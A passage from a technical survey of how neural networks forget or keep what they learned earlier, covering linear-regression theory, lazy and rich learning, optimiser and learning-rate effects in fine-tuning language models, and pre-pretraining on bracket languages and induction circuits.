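$$\frac{1}{2}(\cos^2\theta)^{k-1}(1-\cos^2\theta)$$

The scale is the average squared error over both tasks, with inputs and true weights of length at most 1.

| Angle between the tasks | Each task seen once | Each task seen ten times |
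|---:|---:|---:|
| 10° | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| 45° | 0.125 | below 0.000001 |
| 80° | 0.015 | below 0.000001 |

Nearly identical tasks cause little forgetting at first, but each repetition corrects only a little of the remaining error. In the two-weight example, each return to the old input and then the new one halves the error on the old input, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, and the weights approach (4, 0). Fine-tuning doesn't normally return to the pretraining data, so the single-pass column is closer to common practice.

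A gradual sequence of tasks can cause more forgetting than an abrupt change. Evron and colleagues construct sequences in which the model forgets almost everything, and the effect can be seen in a small version with two weights. Suppose the model has fitted a first task, but its weights are still at distance 1 from those that solve all the tasks. If the next task's input is at 90 degrees to the first, training removes the whole distance and the model forgets nothing. If the input instead turns by 9 degrees in each of ten tasks, and the model is trained to a perfect fit on each, every task removes only about 1% of the distance and changes the direction of what remains. After the tenth task, 88% of the distance remains, all of it along the first task's input, and the squared error on that first task has risen from 0 to 0.78.

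Such sequences need their tasks in a particular order. If the tasks recur in a fixed cycle or at random, forgetting tends to zero. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, later proved that a random order prevents catastrophic forgetting in long sequences even when no task recurs. One of their upper bounds on forgetting doesn't depend on the number of weights. It falls with the inverse fourth root of the number of tasks, so reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many tasks.

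All of this assumes that the tasks agree on the right weights. Fine-tuning often changes the desired answer, for example when a model that continued any text has to start refusing some requests. Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, allow each task its own true weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and draw the inputs at random. With $n$ examples per task, $p$ weights and no noise, the expected rise in error on the first task is

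$$-\frac{n}{p}\left(1-\frac{n}{p}\right)\|w_1\|^2+\frac{n}{p}\|w_2-w_1\|^2$$

When both true weight vectors have length 1, and there are 50 examples per task and 100 weights, forgetting is −0.25 for identical tasks, meaning that the second task improves performance on the first. Forgetting is 0.75 if the true weight vectors are at right angles and 1.75 if they are opposite. Less similar tasks always cause more forgetting here, whereas Evron and colleagues found intermediate similarity to be worst after one pass. These results are compatible because Evron and colleagues vary the overlap between inputs while keeping the true weights the same, and Lin and colleagues vary the true weights.

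Lin and colleagues show a case with four tasks in which making the first two more alike increases forgetting instead of reducing it. They saw the same pattern in a small image network trained on handwritten digits. They also find that the best task order for limiting forgetting puts dissimilar tasks next to each other early on.

The formula implies that forgetting shrinks to zero as the model grows. With 1,000 weights instead of 100, training on the unrelated tasks raises the error on the first task by only 0.05. But that error was already 0.95 right after training on the first task, compared with 1 for a model that had learned nothing. The larger model forgets little partly because it had learned so little from 50 examples, so this is weak evidence that size protects large pretrained networks from forgetting.

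### Lazy and rich learning

A linear model has fixed inputs, but a neural network also learns features, the internal signals it computes from the input. In lazy learning, the features hardly change and the network behaves almost like a linear model around its starting weights, so the closest-solution result is a good guide. In rich learning, also called feature learning, training changes the features.

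How much fine-tuning changes a network's features depends partly on the size of the starting weights and on how that size is divided between layers. For example, a network with one feature might output $w \times v$ for the input 1, where the first-layer weight $w$ sets the strength of the feature and the second-layer weight $v$ reads it out. Suppose the output is 1 and the target is 2. Starting from $w = v = 1$, gradient descent with very small steps raises both weights to about 1.41, so the feature changes by 41%. Starting from $w = 10$ and $v = 0.1$, it ends near $w = 10.0015$ and $v = 0.2$, so the feature changes by only about 0.015%. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the smaller weight changes much more.

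In *From Lazy to Rich*, Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) derive exact solutions for the training of two-layer linear networks across the range from lazy to rich learning. They find that later tasks can overwrite earlier ones however the weight is divided between the layers. Lazy learning preserves features, but a network can still give wrong answers on old data if the way it uses those features to produce outputs changes.

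More feature learning seems to bring more forgetting. In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) used a setting that moves an image network smoothly from lazy (near 0, with little feature learning) to rich (1, with strong feature learning). Richer learning always lowered the error when the network trained on all ten classes of an image dataset together. When the classes arrived in successive tasks, the final error was lowest at a setting of about 0.1, and forgetting rose sharply above that. Strong feature learning helped only if the tasks were very similar. Wider networks forgot less only where the extra width made them lazier, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether larger networks forget less.

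### How pretraining makes features cheaper to reuse

Starting weights can also influence learning without preserving any old answers. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) analyse this in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, using a diagonal linear network. The network gives each input two pairs of weights, each with its own $w$ and $v$. The input's coefficient is the product $wv$ from one pair minus the product from the other, which allows negative coefficients. The network therefore computes the same function as linear regression but learns it differently.

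The network first trains on the pretraining task until it fits perfectly. Anguita and colleagues then give both copies the sum of their first-layer weights and set all the readout weights to a chosen value $\gamma$. The copies now cancel, so the network always outputs zero, but the first-layer weights are still large for the inputs that mattered in pretraining. Finally, the network trains on the new task until it fits that perfectly too.

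Theorem 4.1 states which of the many fitting solutions the network reaches. It is the one that minimises a total penalty, to which each new coefficient $z$ contributes

$$q_k(z)=\frac{1}{4}\left(2z\,\mathrm{arcsinh}\frac{2z}{\sqrt{k}}+\sqrt{k}-\sqrt{k+4z^2}\right)$$

Nobody adds this penalty to the loss. It describes the effect of gradient descent from these particular starting weights. Pretraining enters through $k$, which differs between inputs:

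$$k=\left(2c(1+b)\left(1+\sqrt{1+(\beta/c)^2}\right)+\gamma^2\right)^2$$

Here $\beta$ is the input's coefficient after pretraining. The weights before pretraining have overall scale $c = w^2+v^2$, and $b$ is their balance between layers, which ranges from −1 if all the weight is in the readout to 1 if it is all in the first layer.

With $c = 0.025$, $b = 0$ and $\gamma = 0$, an input that pretraining never used has $k = 0.01$, and one with an old coefficient near 5 has $k = 100$. The penalty for a new coefficient of 1 is about 1.37 on the unused input and about 0.05 on the used one, roughly 27 times smaller. Suppose the only new example has both inputs equal to 1 and a target of 1. Any two coefficients that add up to 1 will fit it, but the penalty is lowest when they are in the ratio of the two values of $\sqrt{k}$, which is 100 to 1. The network therefore assigns 0.99 to the used input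 and 0.01 to the unused one. A second example could reverse this split completely. If it contained only the used input and had a target of 0, the coefficients would have to be 0 for the used input and 1 for the unused one, whatever the penalty.

The value of $k$ also affects how widely the network spreads its solution across inputs. For a large $k$ the penalty is nearly quadratic, so doubling a coefficient from 1 to 2 quadruples its penalty, which favours many small coefficients over a few large ones. With $k = 0.01$, the same doubling multiplies the penalty by only about 2.5, which favours sparse solutions that use few inputs. Anguita and colleagues call the first case lazy and the second rich. In either case the penalty may or may not depend on pretraining, which gives four regimes.

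| Regime | Solution it favours | Settings that lead to it | New task it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | Few inputs, old or new | Most weight in the readout before pretraining, then a readout reset near zero | Uses a few inputs that pretraining did not |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Many of the old inputs | Small overall scale, most weight in the first layer | Uses the same inputs as pretraining |
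| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Many inputs, old or new | Very large overall scale or readout reset | None of the cases compared |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Few inputs, preferably old | Small overall scale, intermediate balance | Uses a small subset of the old inputs |

A network can't have both the strongest preference for old inputs and the strongest preference for few inputs, and the fourth regime is a compromise between the two. Of the regimes here, the third comes closest to washing out the prior. With $c = 100$ and the other settings unchanged, $\sqrt{k}$ is 400.25 for the used inputs and 400 for the unused ones, and the network splits the coefficient almost evenly. Pretraining was just as successful as before, but the starting scale was so large that pretraining made little relative difference to the first-layer weights.

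Pretraining on too little data weakens these effects. If the network has learned the pretraining task poorly, the balance between layers makes little difference because there is little worth reusing. With better but still imperfect pretraining, a smaller first layer can help even if the new task uses exactly the same inputs, because fine-tuning can then correct them.

### Tests in deeper networks

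Anguita and colleagues tested the settings on a ResNet, a deep image-recognition network. They pretrained it on 98 of the 100 classes in an image dataset and fine-tuned it to tell the other two apart, repeating this for fifty random pairs of classes. Starting pretraining with smaller weights in the early layers improved accuracy on new images after fine-tuning, as the theory predicts. Larger weights throughout the network reduced accuracy, and shrinking the final layer before fine-tuning helped for intermediate amounts of data. Smaller early weights also helped with a different optimiser, with a 60/40 split of the classes, and when the new task was to classify house numbers. The individual settings did not always rank in the predicted order, but these discrepancies were not statistically significant.

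After fine-tuning, the final layer's activations varied along fewer dimensions, and nearly all of those dimensions were already present in the pretrained network. The rich, pretraining-dependent regime should produce this pattern, which is more specific evidence for that regime than accuracy alone.

The transformer they tested was much smaller, with one hidden layer. It first learned to add and multiply numbers and give the remainder after division by 33, 145 or 194. It then trained on nine divisors: the original three, three new ones that shared a prime factor with them, such as 55, and three new ones that shared none, such as 49. Smaller initial embeddings generally gave a lower error. The divisors with no shared factor were noticeably harder.

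These results support the claim that weight scales chosen before pretraining still matter in fine-tuning. They support the four regimes less strongly, because the image experiments did not control how many features the new task needed or how many it shared with pretraining.

### Fine-tuning without resetting the output

The reset makes the theory easier to solve. Within each copy of the diagonal network, the signs of the coefficients can't change during training, so without the reset the network would also favour coefficients with the same sign as before. But the reset also removes what a study of forgetting would measure. In ordinary linear regression, an input absent from the new data keeps its old coefficient, whereas in this theory the reset sets that coefficient to zero before fine-tuning begins, and it stays there. The theory therefore predicts what a pretrained network will learn next,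 but not which old answers it will still give.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) start a diagonal network with 100 inputs from its pretrained coefficients and train it on a task that shares some of those inputs, with fewer examples than inputs. Every run reaches almost zero training error. With small steps, the network keeps much of its coefficients on the old inputs that the new task doesn't need, while large steps erase a substantial part of them. They draw on the explanation that large, noisy steps act as if the starting weights had been smaller, which pushes the network towards rich learning and sparse solutions. They also found that smaller steps preserve more of what was learned in pretraining in language models with a billion weights.

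Anguita and colleagues' theorem assumes infinitely small steps, so it can't show this effect. The closest-solution result also doesn't hold exactly under Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately. For a new input of (2, 1), plain gradient descent moves the first weight twice as far as the second. Adam's first step moves both by the same amount, so it also changes the weights in a direction perpendicular to the input. Most of these theoretical models also assume training on fixed data until the model fits it exactly. Developers usually stop training language models earlier, and in on-policy RL the data changes as the model does.

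Nonlinear networks can lose old features in another way. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a network in which pretraining has assigned a separate group of neurons to each task's feature. Fine-tuning then uses data from only one task. Neurons in the other groups that are already sufficiently aligned with that task's feature turn towards it at least as fast as the neurons originally assigned to it, and they have lost their own features by the time the network has learned the task. The theorem covers only those neurons, so it doesn't predict that fine-tuning on one task will erase every other feature.

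## How optimiser settings preserve or erase the starting point

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured how much a trained network still depends on its starting weights. They trained ResNet-9, a nine-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The starting weights were random and scaled to between 0.1 and 2.5 times a standard size. For each way of training, they averaged test accuracy over ten runs at each scale, then subtracted the lowest average from the highest. They call this spread initialisation memory. A spread of zero means that the effect of the starting weights' size on test accuracy has washed out, though other effects of the starting weights may remain.

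### Initialisation memory in image networks

The experiment compared five optimisers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random batch of training examples. A second version added momentum, a running average of recent gradients. The others were Adam, AdamW and Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts the update to a whole weight matrix so that it is about equally strong in every direction. All five began with a learning rate of 0.001, which fell gradually over 300 epochs. The experiment covered 25 scales and five batch sizes, with 6,250 networks in total.

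With batches of 128, the SGD networks classified more than 99.5% of the training images correctly at every scale of starting weights. But their test accuracy ranged from about 85% for the smallest starting weights to about 59% for the largest, a spread of 26.5 points. The spread was 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon. Weight decay can't explain the difference, because Adam ran without it. SGD networks that started with larger weights also ended with larger weights, while the other three optimisers produced final weights of similar size regardless of the starting scale.

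These figures come from the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which Adam sometimes reached after only a few epochs. The contrast between SGD and Adam also held after all 300 epochs, again with batches of 128. The two extreme scales were then 24 points apart on validation images under SGD and 2 points apart under Adam.

Training longer with SGD hardly reduced the spread. With batches of 16, it was 22.8 points after 300 epochs and 21.9 after 5,000, although the longer experiment had only one run per scale. Higher learning rates reduced the spread more, and combining them with weight decay reduced it most. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.01, the spread was 0.3 points at both batch sizes.

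Das and colleagues also tried a standard, well-tuned recipe of SGD with momentum, a learning rate of 0.1, mild weight decay and randomly flipped and cropped training images. With batches of 128, test accuracy was 94.2% from both the smallest and the largest starting weights. They didn't test the scales in between.

Deeper networks had slightly smaller spreads under SGD, 24.2 points with 56 layers and 20.4 with 110. But many of these networks failed to fit even the training images when they started from large weights, so their spread partly reflects difficulty in training.

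### Three forgetting clocks

Das and colleagues argue that the number of epochs is a poor measure of how much a network has forgotten about its start. They propose three running totals, or clocks, for three causes of forgetting:

$$T_{\mathrm{SGD}}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_k \alpha_k^2,\qquad T_{\mathrm{decay}}=\delta\sum_k\alpha_k,\qquad T_{\mathrm{adapt}}=\sum_k\alpha_k$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the learning rate at step $k$, $B$ is the batch size and $\delta$ is the strength of weight decay.

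The small network with output $w \times v$ shows where these formulas come from. If gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, $w^2-v^2$ never changes. In the earlier example, training moved the weights from 10 and 0.1 to about 10.0015 and 0.2, and $w^2-v^2$ was 99.99 before and after. More training of the same kind can't change this number, so the trained weights keep some information about the starting weights.

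Steps of ordinary size do remove it, but slowly. Each step multiplies $w^2-v^2$ by $1-\alpha^2g^2$, where $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output, so a learning rate ten times smaller makes the effect of each step a hundred times smaller. Once the network fits the data well, $g$ averages about zero over the whole training set but still varies between batches, with a variance proportional to $1/B$. The factor $\alpha^2/B$ in the first clock comes from combining this variance with the $\alpha^2$ in each step.

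Weight decay multiplies both weights by $1-\alpha\delta$ at each step, so $w^2-v^2$ falls to roughly $e^{-2T_{\mathrm{decay}}}$ of its original value. When $T_{\mathrm{decay}}$ reaches 1, about 14% is left.

Adam rescales the steps for $w$ and $v$ separately, so the changes in $w^2$ and $v^2$ no longer nearly cancel. Each step therefore changes $w^2-v^2$ in proportion to $\alpha$, rather than $\alpha^2$ as in plain gradient descent. From weights of 10 and 0.1, with a learning rate of 0.01 and half the squared error as the loss, Adam's first step changes $w^2-v^2$ by about 0.2, compared with 0.01 for plain gradient descent. Adam's step increases the difference in this example, so the third clock measures how fast the trace can change, not whether it fades. The evidence that it fades comes from the experiments.

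The training set had 40,000 images, so 300 epochs with batches of 128 take 93,750 steps. At a constant learning rate of 0.001, the SGD clock reaches $93{,}750\times0.001^2/128$, or 0.0007. With a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 16, training takes 750,000 steps and the clock reaches $750{,}000\times0.01^2/16$, or 4.7, 6,400 times as much. Extending the first schedule to 5,000 epochs multiplies its clock by only 17. Das and colleagues give these three values, and the others in the table come from the same formula. The table covers SGD without momentum or weight decay.

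| Learning rate | Batch size | Epochs | SGD clock | Spread in test accuracy (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.001 | 128 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 0.001 | 128 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 300 | 0.047 | 22.8 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 300 | 0.073 | 23.8 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 5,000 | 0.78 | 21.9 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 0.1 | 128 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 300 | 469 | 4.5 |

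The clock puts the runs in almost the right order but predicts the size of the spread less well. A spread of 4.5 points remains even at a clock value of 469, although those networks had learned only 91% of the training images. The clock values also don't account for the gradual fall in the learning rate during the 300-epoch runs. Including it would reduce them to about 38% of the figures shown.

The weight-decay clock also tracks the spread well. With batches of 128, a learning rate of 0.01 with a decay of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.001 with a decay of 0.01 both give a clock value of 0.94, and their spreads were similar, at 17.4 and 18.5 points. Raising the decay in the first setting to 0.005 increased the clock value to 4.7 and reduced the spread to 0.9 points.

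### From random weights to pretrained ones

All of these networks started from random weights, and the experiment was designed to vary only their scale. Pretrained weights hold features learned from a great deal of data, so applying the clocks to them is an inference. Das and colleagues list language models among the cases still to be tested.

If the clocks did carry over, a typical fine-tuning run would be too short to erase much of the starting point. For example, 2,000 steps of AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00001 would bring the third clock to 0.02, compared with about 94 for the Adam image networks with batches of 128. Weight decay would hardly shrink the weights either, as in the linear example. But even a small change to the weights can damage a particular ability, and the clocks don't measure that damage.

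The image networks most influenced by their starting weights had the most uneven test accuracy, because large random weights were a bad starting point. But a developer who fine-tunes a good pretrained model usually wants to keep most of what it learned.

### The learning rate in language models

Experiments on language models mostly measure forgetting rather than washout, but they consistently show that lower learning rates preserve more of what a model learned in pretraining. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models on assistant conversations at a range of learning rates, then compared checkpoints that had reached the same training loss. The checkpoints trained at higher rates scored lower on six tests of general ability, and because the losses matched, a better fit to the new data doesn't explain the extra forgetting.

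The higher rates also changed the models' features more. Rofin and colleagues measured the angle between the main directions of a model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning. The angle grew fastest early in training. Doubling the length of a step roughly doubles how far it rotates the features but less than doubles the drop in loss, so the features of a model trained with long steps have rotated further by the time it reaches a given loss.

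Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, propose a schedule called FINCH that sets the learning rate according to the current loss. It is based on an upper bound on how much the loss on old tasks can rise in one step of SGD:

$$\Delta L_{\mathrm{old}}\leq C_1\alpha\sqrt{L}+C_2\alpha^2L$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the current batch of new data, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants that depend on the network. When $\alpha$ is small, the first term dominates.

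The proof first bounds how much the probability of any old answer can change, using the length of the update, which is the learning rate times the length of the gradient. It then shows that the length of the gradient is at most a constant times the gap between the model's probabilities and the target ones. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result about KL divergence, that gap is at most a constant times $\sqrt{L}$.

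FINCH keeps $\alpha\sqrt{L}$ roughly constant by using

$$\alpha=\min\left(\frac{\alpha_{\mathrm{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar L+\varepsilon}},\ \alpha_{\max}\right)$$

where $\bar L$ is a running average of the loss, $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero and $\alpha_{\max}$ is 0.00005. If $\alpha_{\mathrm{base}}$ is 0.00001, the learning rate is 0.000005 at a loss of 4, then 0.00001 at a loss of 1, and it reaches the maximum at a loss of 0.04. The steps are therefore smallest early on, which is also when Rofin and colleagues saw features change fastest.

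The bound is weak support for the schedule, so the case for FINCH rests on its experimental results. The bound describes the worst case and ignores the relationship between the old and new data, which matters a great deal even in linear regression. It also assumes SGD, while the experiments used AdamW, which divides out much of the gradient's size. In one control experiment, Prashant and colleagues cut the maximum gradient length to a hundredth of its usual value, and forgetting in a model with 4 billion weights fell only from 9.6 to 8.3 points.

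### What a low learning rate costs

Prashant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B on three subjects the models knew little about: facts about invented authors, undergraduate chemistry and instructions in Galician. They measured forgetting as the average change in score on four general benchmarks. Across the six combinations of model and subject, the net loss totalled 61.9 points with ordinary SFT and 3.9 with FINCH, a reduction of 93%. Counting only the losses, the FINCH total is 5.7 points and the reduction is 91%.

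A low learning rate on an ordinary schedule preserved almost as much as FINCH, whose main advantage was on the new tasks. Prashant and colleagues chose the highest rate that kept forgetting below 2 points on validation data, which cut the total loss by 92%, to 4.9 points.

| New task | Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary SFT | Low learning rate | FINCH |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Invented authors | Qwen3-4B | 53.5 | 83.5 | 65.8 | 83.3 |
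| Invented authors | Llama-3-8B | 52.8 | 83.3 | 69.5 | 84.3 |
| Chemistry | Qwen3-4B | 29.2 | 62.5 | 56.7 | 65.0 |
| Chemistry | Llama-3-8B | 38.3 | 55.8 | 51.7 | 56.7 |
| Galician | Qwen3-4B | 50.0 | 89.0 | 77.5 | 90.0 |
| Galician | Llama-3-8B | 50.0 | 97.0 | 94.0 | 98.5 |

The first four rows give accuracy. The Galician rows give the fine-tuned model's percentage of wins against the original model, adjusted for ties. The low learning rate fell furthest behind ordinary SFT on the invented authors, where it achieved about half the improvement. The facts about these authors were entirely new to the models.

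Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) found in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that a lower learning rate can preserve much more general ability with only a small loss on the new task. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry with many combinations of learning rate and batch size, then tested nine kinds of general ability. The combination with the best total performance across chemistry and the general tests gained 34.6 points on chemistry and lost 1.4 on the general tests. The combination that was best for chemistry alone gained 2.2 points more on chemistry but lost another 7.1 on the general tests.

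Questions from the American bar exam were harder to learn without forgetting. The best combination gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9, and when Joshi and colleagues allowed no more than 3 points of forgetting, the gain shrank to 7.3. Training for three epochs instead of two at low learning rates didn't fully make up the difference. So the amount of learning lost by using a low learning rate varies greatly between tasks, and a developer has to measure both learning and forgetting to see the trade-off.

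The SGD and Adam clocks predict the effect of batch size less well. Over a fixed number of epochs, smaller batches mean more steps, so both clocks run further and predict more erasure. But Joshi and colleagues found that, below the learning rate at which forgetting became severe, models trained with smaller batches generally learned the new task as well or better, apparently without extra forgetting. They also found no noticeable difference in how far the weights had moved between runs that forgot badly and runs that didn't, so distance from the start, at least as they measured it, is a poor guide to which abilities survive.

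### Matching the pretraining optimiser

The image networks retained far more of their starting point when trained using SGD at a low learning rate than when trained using Adam. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, report an apparently opposite result for language models. They pretrained one copy of GPT-2 small with AdamW and another with Muon, then fine-tuned both on mathematics, instruction following and code. For each optimiser, they tried many learning rates and compared the loss on pretraining text at equal loss on the new task. Fine-tuning with the same optimiser used in pretraining always caused less forgetting than switching to the other. Models fine-tuned with SGD learned the new tasks reasonably well but forgot significantly more than those fine-tuned with either AdamW or Muon.

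To explain this, Liu and colleagues approximate the forgetting caused by a change $\Delta W$ in one layer's weights as

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W x\|^2$$

where $x$ is the layer's input on pretraining text and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over that text. As in linear regression, a change costs nothing if it lies in directions that the old inputs never use. Pretraining with AdamW produced sparser inputs, with more of their size in a few values, than pretraining with Muon. Under simplifying assumptions, Liu and colleagues prove that an optimiser from the same family makes changes that suit those inputs nearly as well as possible.

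The evidence is weaker for larger models. Liu and colleagues also got the best results with AdamW when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a model pretrained with AdamW, on mathematics. But they had no Muon-pretrained model of suitable size for the reverse test, so AdamW may simply be better for this kind of fine-tuning, whichever optimiser was used in pretraining.

The two results on SGD are compatible because the comparisons hold different things constant. Das and colleagues gave every optimiser the same initial learning rate, 0.001, which changes the weights much less with SGD than with Adam. Liu and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each optimiser and compared models that had learned the new task equally well. SGD needs larger steps to match the other optimisers on the new task. In the image networks, too, raising SGD's learning rate to 0.1 cut the spread from 26.5 points to 8.1 with batches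 of 128.

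## How long a structural head start lasts

Fine-tuning is usually much shorter than the training before it, which makes the effects of the earlier stage more likely to last. Some researchers reverse the proportions by training a random network briefly on artificial data, a stage called pre-pretraining, and then pretraining it as usual on far more text. The artificial data has structure but no meaning, for example strings of brackets or the output of a sorting program. Any head start on English must therefore come from general ways of processing sequences, or from weights that are easier to train.

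### Pre-pretraining on brackets

The best-studied kind of artificial data is $k$-Shuffle Dyck, a formal language with $k$ types of bracket. Each closing bracket needs an earlier opening bracket of the same type, but pairs may cross, as in `([{])}`. To predict which brackets can come next, a model has to keep track of the ones still open. Pre-pretraining uses only ordinary next-token prediction, without the meta-learning used in inductive bias distillation.

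Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained a model with 1 billion weights on 1.63 billion tokens of web text. A second model, trained first on about 30 million tokens of Shuffle-Dyck, an artificial language of matched brackets, reached the same final loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer. In models with 160 million weights, a first stage on random strings raised the final loss, so the benefit depends on the data used in that stage. The best first stage on brackets lasted 500 steps, and longer ones gave worse results on web text.

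Hu and colleagues then tested whether the smaller model still used what it had learned from brackets. Right after the first stage, they searched for the half of its attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. (Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one.) After the model had trained on web text, they disabled the other half by replacing each head's output with its average. The model predicted web text better with the selected heads than with the unselected half or a random half, though not as well as with all its heads. The selected heads were therefore still important, but the test doesn't show whether they still did the same job.

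### An induction circuit that survives a reset

Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, traced a head start to particular weights and worked out what those weights do. They trained donor models on 1 million to 100 million words of English, German or Turkish, on a similar range of Shuffle-Dyck data, or on English text with each word replaced by its part-of-speech tag. They then gave each donor random embeddings, a random output layer and a new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). Finally, they restarted the optimiser and trained the model on fresh English text. A baseline model started from random weights and received only this last round of training. All the models had 127 million weights, and each result is an average of three runs.

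After 10 million words of the second stage, the best English donor had a perplexity 45% below the baseline's. The reduction was 37% for Turkish, 35% for German, 20% for part-of-speech tags and 11% for Shuffle-Dyck. Most of the gain can't have come from knowledge of English, because Turkish and German helped almost as much and the reset had removed everything tied to particular tokens.

Fittschen and colleagues attribute most of the head start to an induction circuit, a group of attention heads that continues repeated patterns. Given the sequence "a b c a b", the circuit predicts "c". In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "c" carries the information "preceded by b". At the second "b", an induction head in a later layer attends to the position with that information and copies its token, "c", to the output. The procedure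 is the same whatever the tokens mean, so it can survive a change of vocabulary.

To test this explanation, Fittschen and colleagues used an English donor trained on 100 million words. In grafting, they copied selected parts of the donor into an otherwise random model. In re-drawing, they reset those parts to random values and kept the rest of the donor. They then trained each model on 30 million words and measured how much of the full donor's gain over the baseline each one achieved.

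| Selected parts | Gain after grafting only these parts | Gain after re-drawing only these parts |
|---|---:|---:|
| First layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 79% | 6% |
| First layer and six random heads from the same layers | 37% | 28% |
| First layer alone | 14% | 30% |
| The six circuit heads without the first layer | 15% | 59% |

The grafted parts make up only 7.7% of the model's weights. The first layer writes the same signal at every position, which the previous-token heads need in order to attend to the previous position regardless of the tokens. Re-drawing that layer alone removes 70% of the gain, and re-drawing the six heads as well removes another 24 points.

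Grafted weights might still carry some trace of language, so Fittschen and colleagues wrote the circuit by hand into a random network, using statistics they had measured on the donor but none of its weights. After 30 million words, the median perplexity was 88.4 for the baseline, 70.9 for the full donor and 70.5 for the hand-built circuit. The hand-built circuit achieved 102% of the donor's gain. This is strong evidence that the circuit's function is enough to produce the head start, at least at 30 million words, the only length at which they tried these interventions.

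### How the baseline catches up

In a single run of 100 million words, the lead of the model with the English donor peaked at about 30%, while it was the only one of the two with induction heads. The lead mostly closed between about 15 million and 30 million words, as the baseline formed its own, and was about 4% at the end. (The 30-million-word experiments above were separate runs with their own learning-rate schedules, and the donor's lead at the end of those was larger.)

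The donor's induction heads survived training, so the advantage faded because the baseline caught up. Fittschen and colleagues started three training runs from the same donor, with different random embeddings, tokenizers and data order, and located the induction heads at the end. Their positions overlapped by an average of 83% between runs, and the heads common to all three runs were the donor's own. Three runs from one set of random weights had no induction heads in common. The evidence that the finished model still relied on the donor's heads is indirect, because it comes from where they attended in random sequences and not from removing them.

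By 300 million words, the English donor's effect on perplexity was within the variation between runs. But in the runs where Fittschen and colleagues located the heads, the heads' positions still depended on the donor at the end of training.

The ranking of the donors also changed with the length of the second stage. The table compares the English and Shuffle-Dyck donors that had the longest first stage. (The 11% above came from a Shuffle-Dyck donor with a shorter one.)

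| Words of English in the second stage | Perplexity reduction, English donor | Perplexity reduction, Shuffle-Dyck donor |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 million | 45% | 3% |
| 30 million | 21% | 8% |
| 100 million | 3% | 4% |
| 300 million | 1% | 3% |

At 300 million words, perplexity was 32.2 with the Shuffle-Dyck donor, 32.9 with the English donor and 33.2 for the baseline. Shuffle-Dyck beat English in all three runs, but only this donor showed the reversal. The four Shuffle-Dyck donors with shorter first stages finished between 33.0 and 33.5, close to the baseline. The source of the lasting advantage is unknown. Shuffle-Dyck donors had no induction heads, and the models that started from them formed these heads no earlier than the baseline did.

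A donor can also slow learning. Donors trained on only 1 million words of English, German or Turkish raised perplexity by 24% to 51% after 10 million or 30 million words of second-stage training. Fittschen and colleagues have no explanation for this.

### Replications and better random weights

Hu and colleagues reported their 33% saving from one run in one language. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) repeated the comparison in six European languages, with three model sizes, two tokenizers and four bracket languages. They trained each model on about 655 million tokens of ordinary text and ran every combination three times with different random seeds, which change the starting weights and other random choices.

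The smallest models covered 48 combinations of natural language, tokenizer and bracket language, each run with three seeds. Pre-pretraining helped in all three runs for 20 combinations and hurt in all three for 6. For the other 22, it helped with some seeds and hurt with others. English benefited most, with consistent gains in 7 of its 8 combinations. The tokenizer also made a large difference, with consistent gains in 15 of the 24 combinations that used the Llama tokenizer and 5 of the 24 that used the Gemma tokenizer. The Gemma tokenizer split the numbers that stood for brackets into separate digits, so the two sets of models saw the bracket languages in different forms.

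These results support the original finding for English but not a general rule. The models had also trained on few tokens for their size, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to the gains in long training.

In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) examined whether an earlier pre-pretraining result had relied on a fair baseline. They first reproduced the result, which used neural cellular automata, grids of symbols that a small random network updates step by step. A model with 400 million weights, trained on these grids and then on about 9 billion tokens of web text, had 5.4% lower perplexity than the baseline. Stern and colleagues then reduced the standard deviation of the random embeddings from 1 to 0.02. This single change improved the baseline by 9.0%, more than pre-pretraining had, and made the two methods indistinguishable.

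The next experiment used a model with 336 million weights, with the random starting weights tuned for both methods. Adding artificial data to a fixed amount of text still helped when there were 50 million or 100 million tokens of text. By 1 billion tokens, the difference was within the variation between seeds. With less suitable starting weights, an advantage remained even at 1 billion. An apparently durable prior can therefore be partly due to poor starting weights in the baseline.

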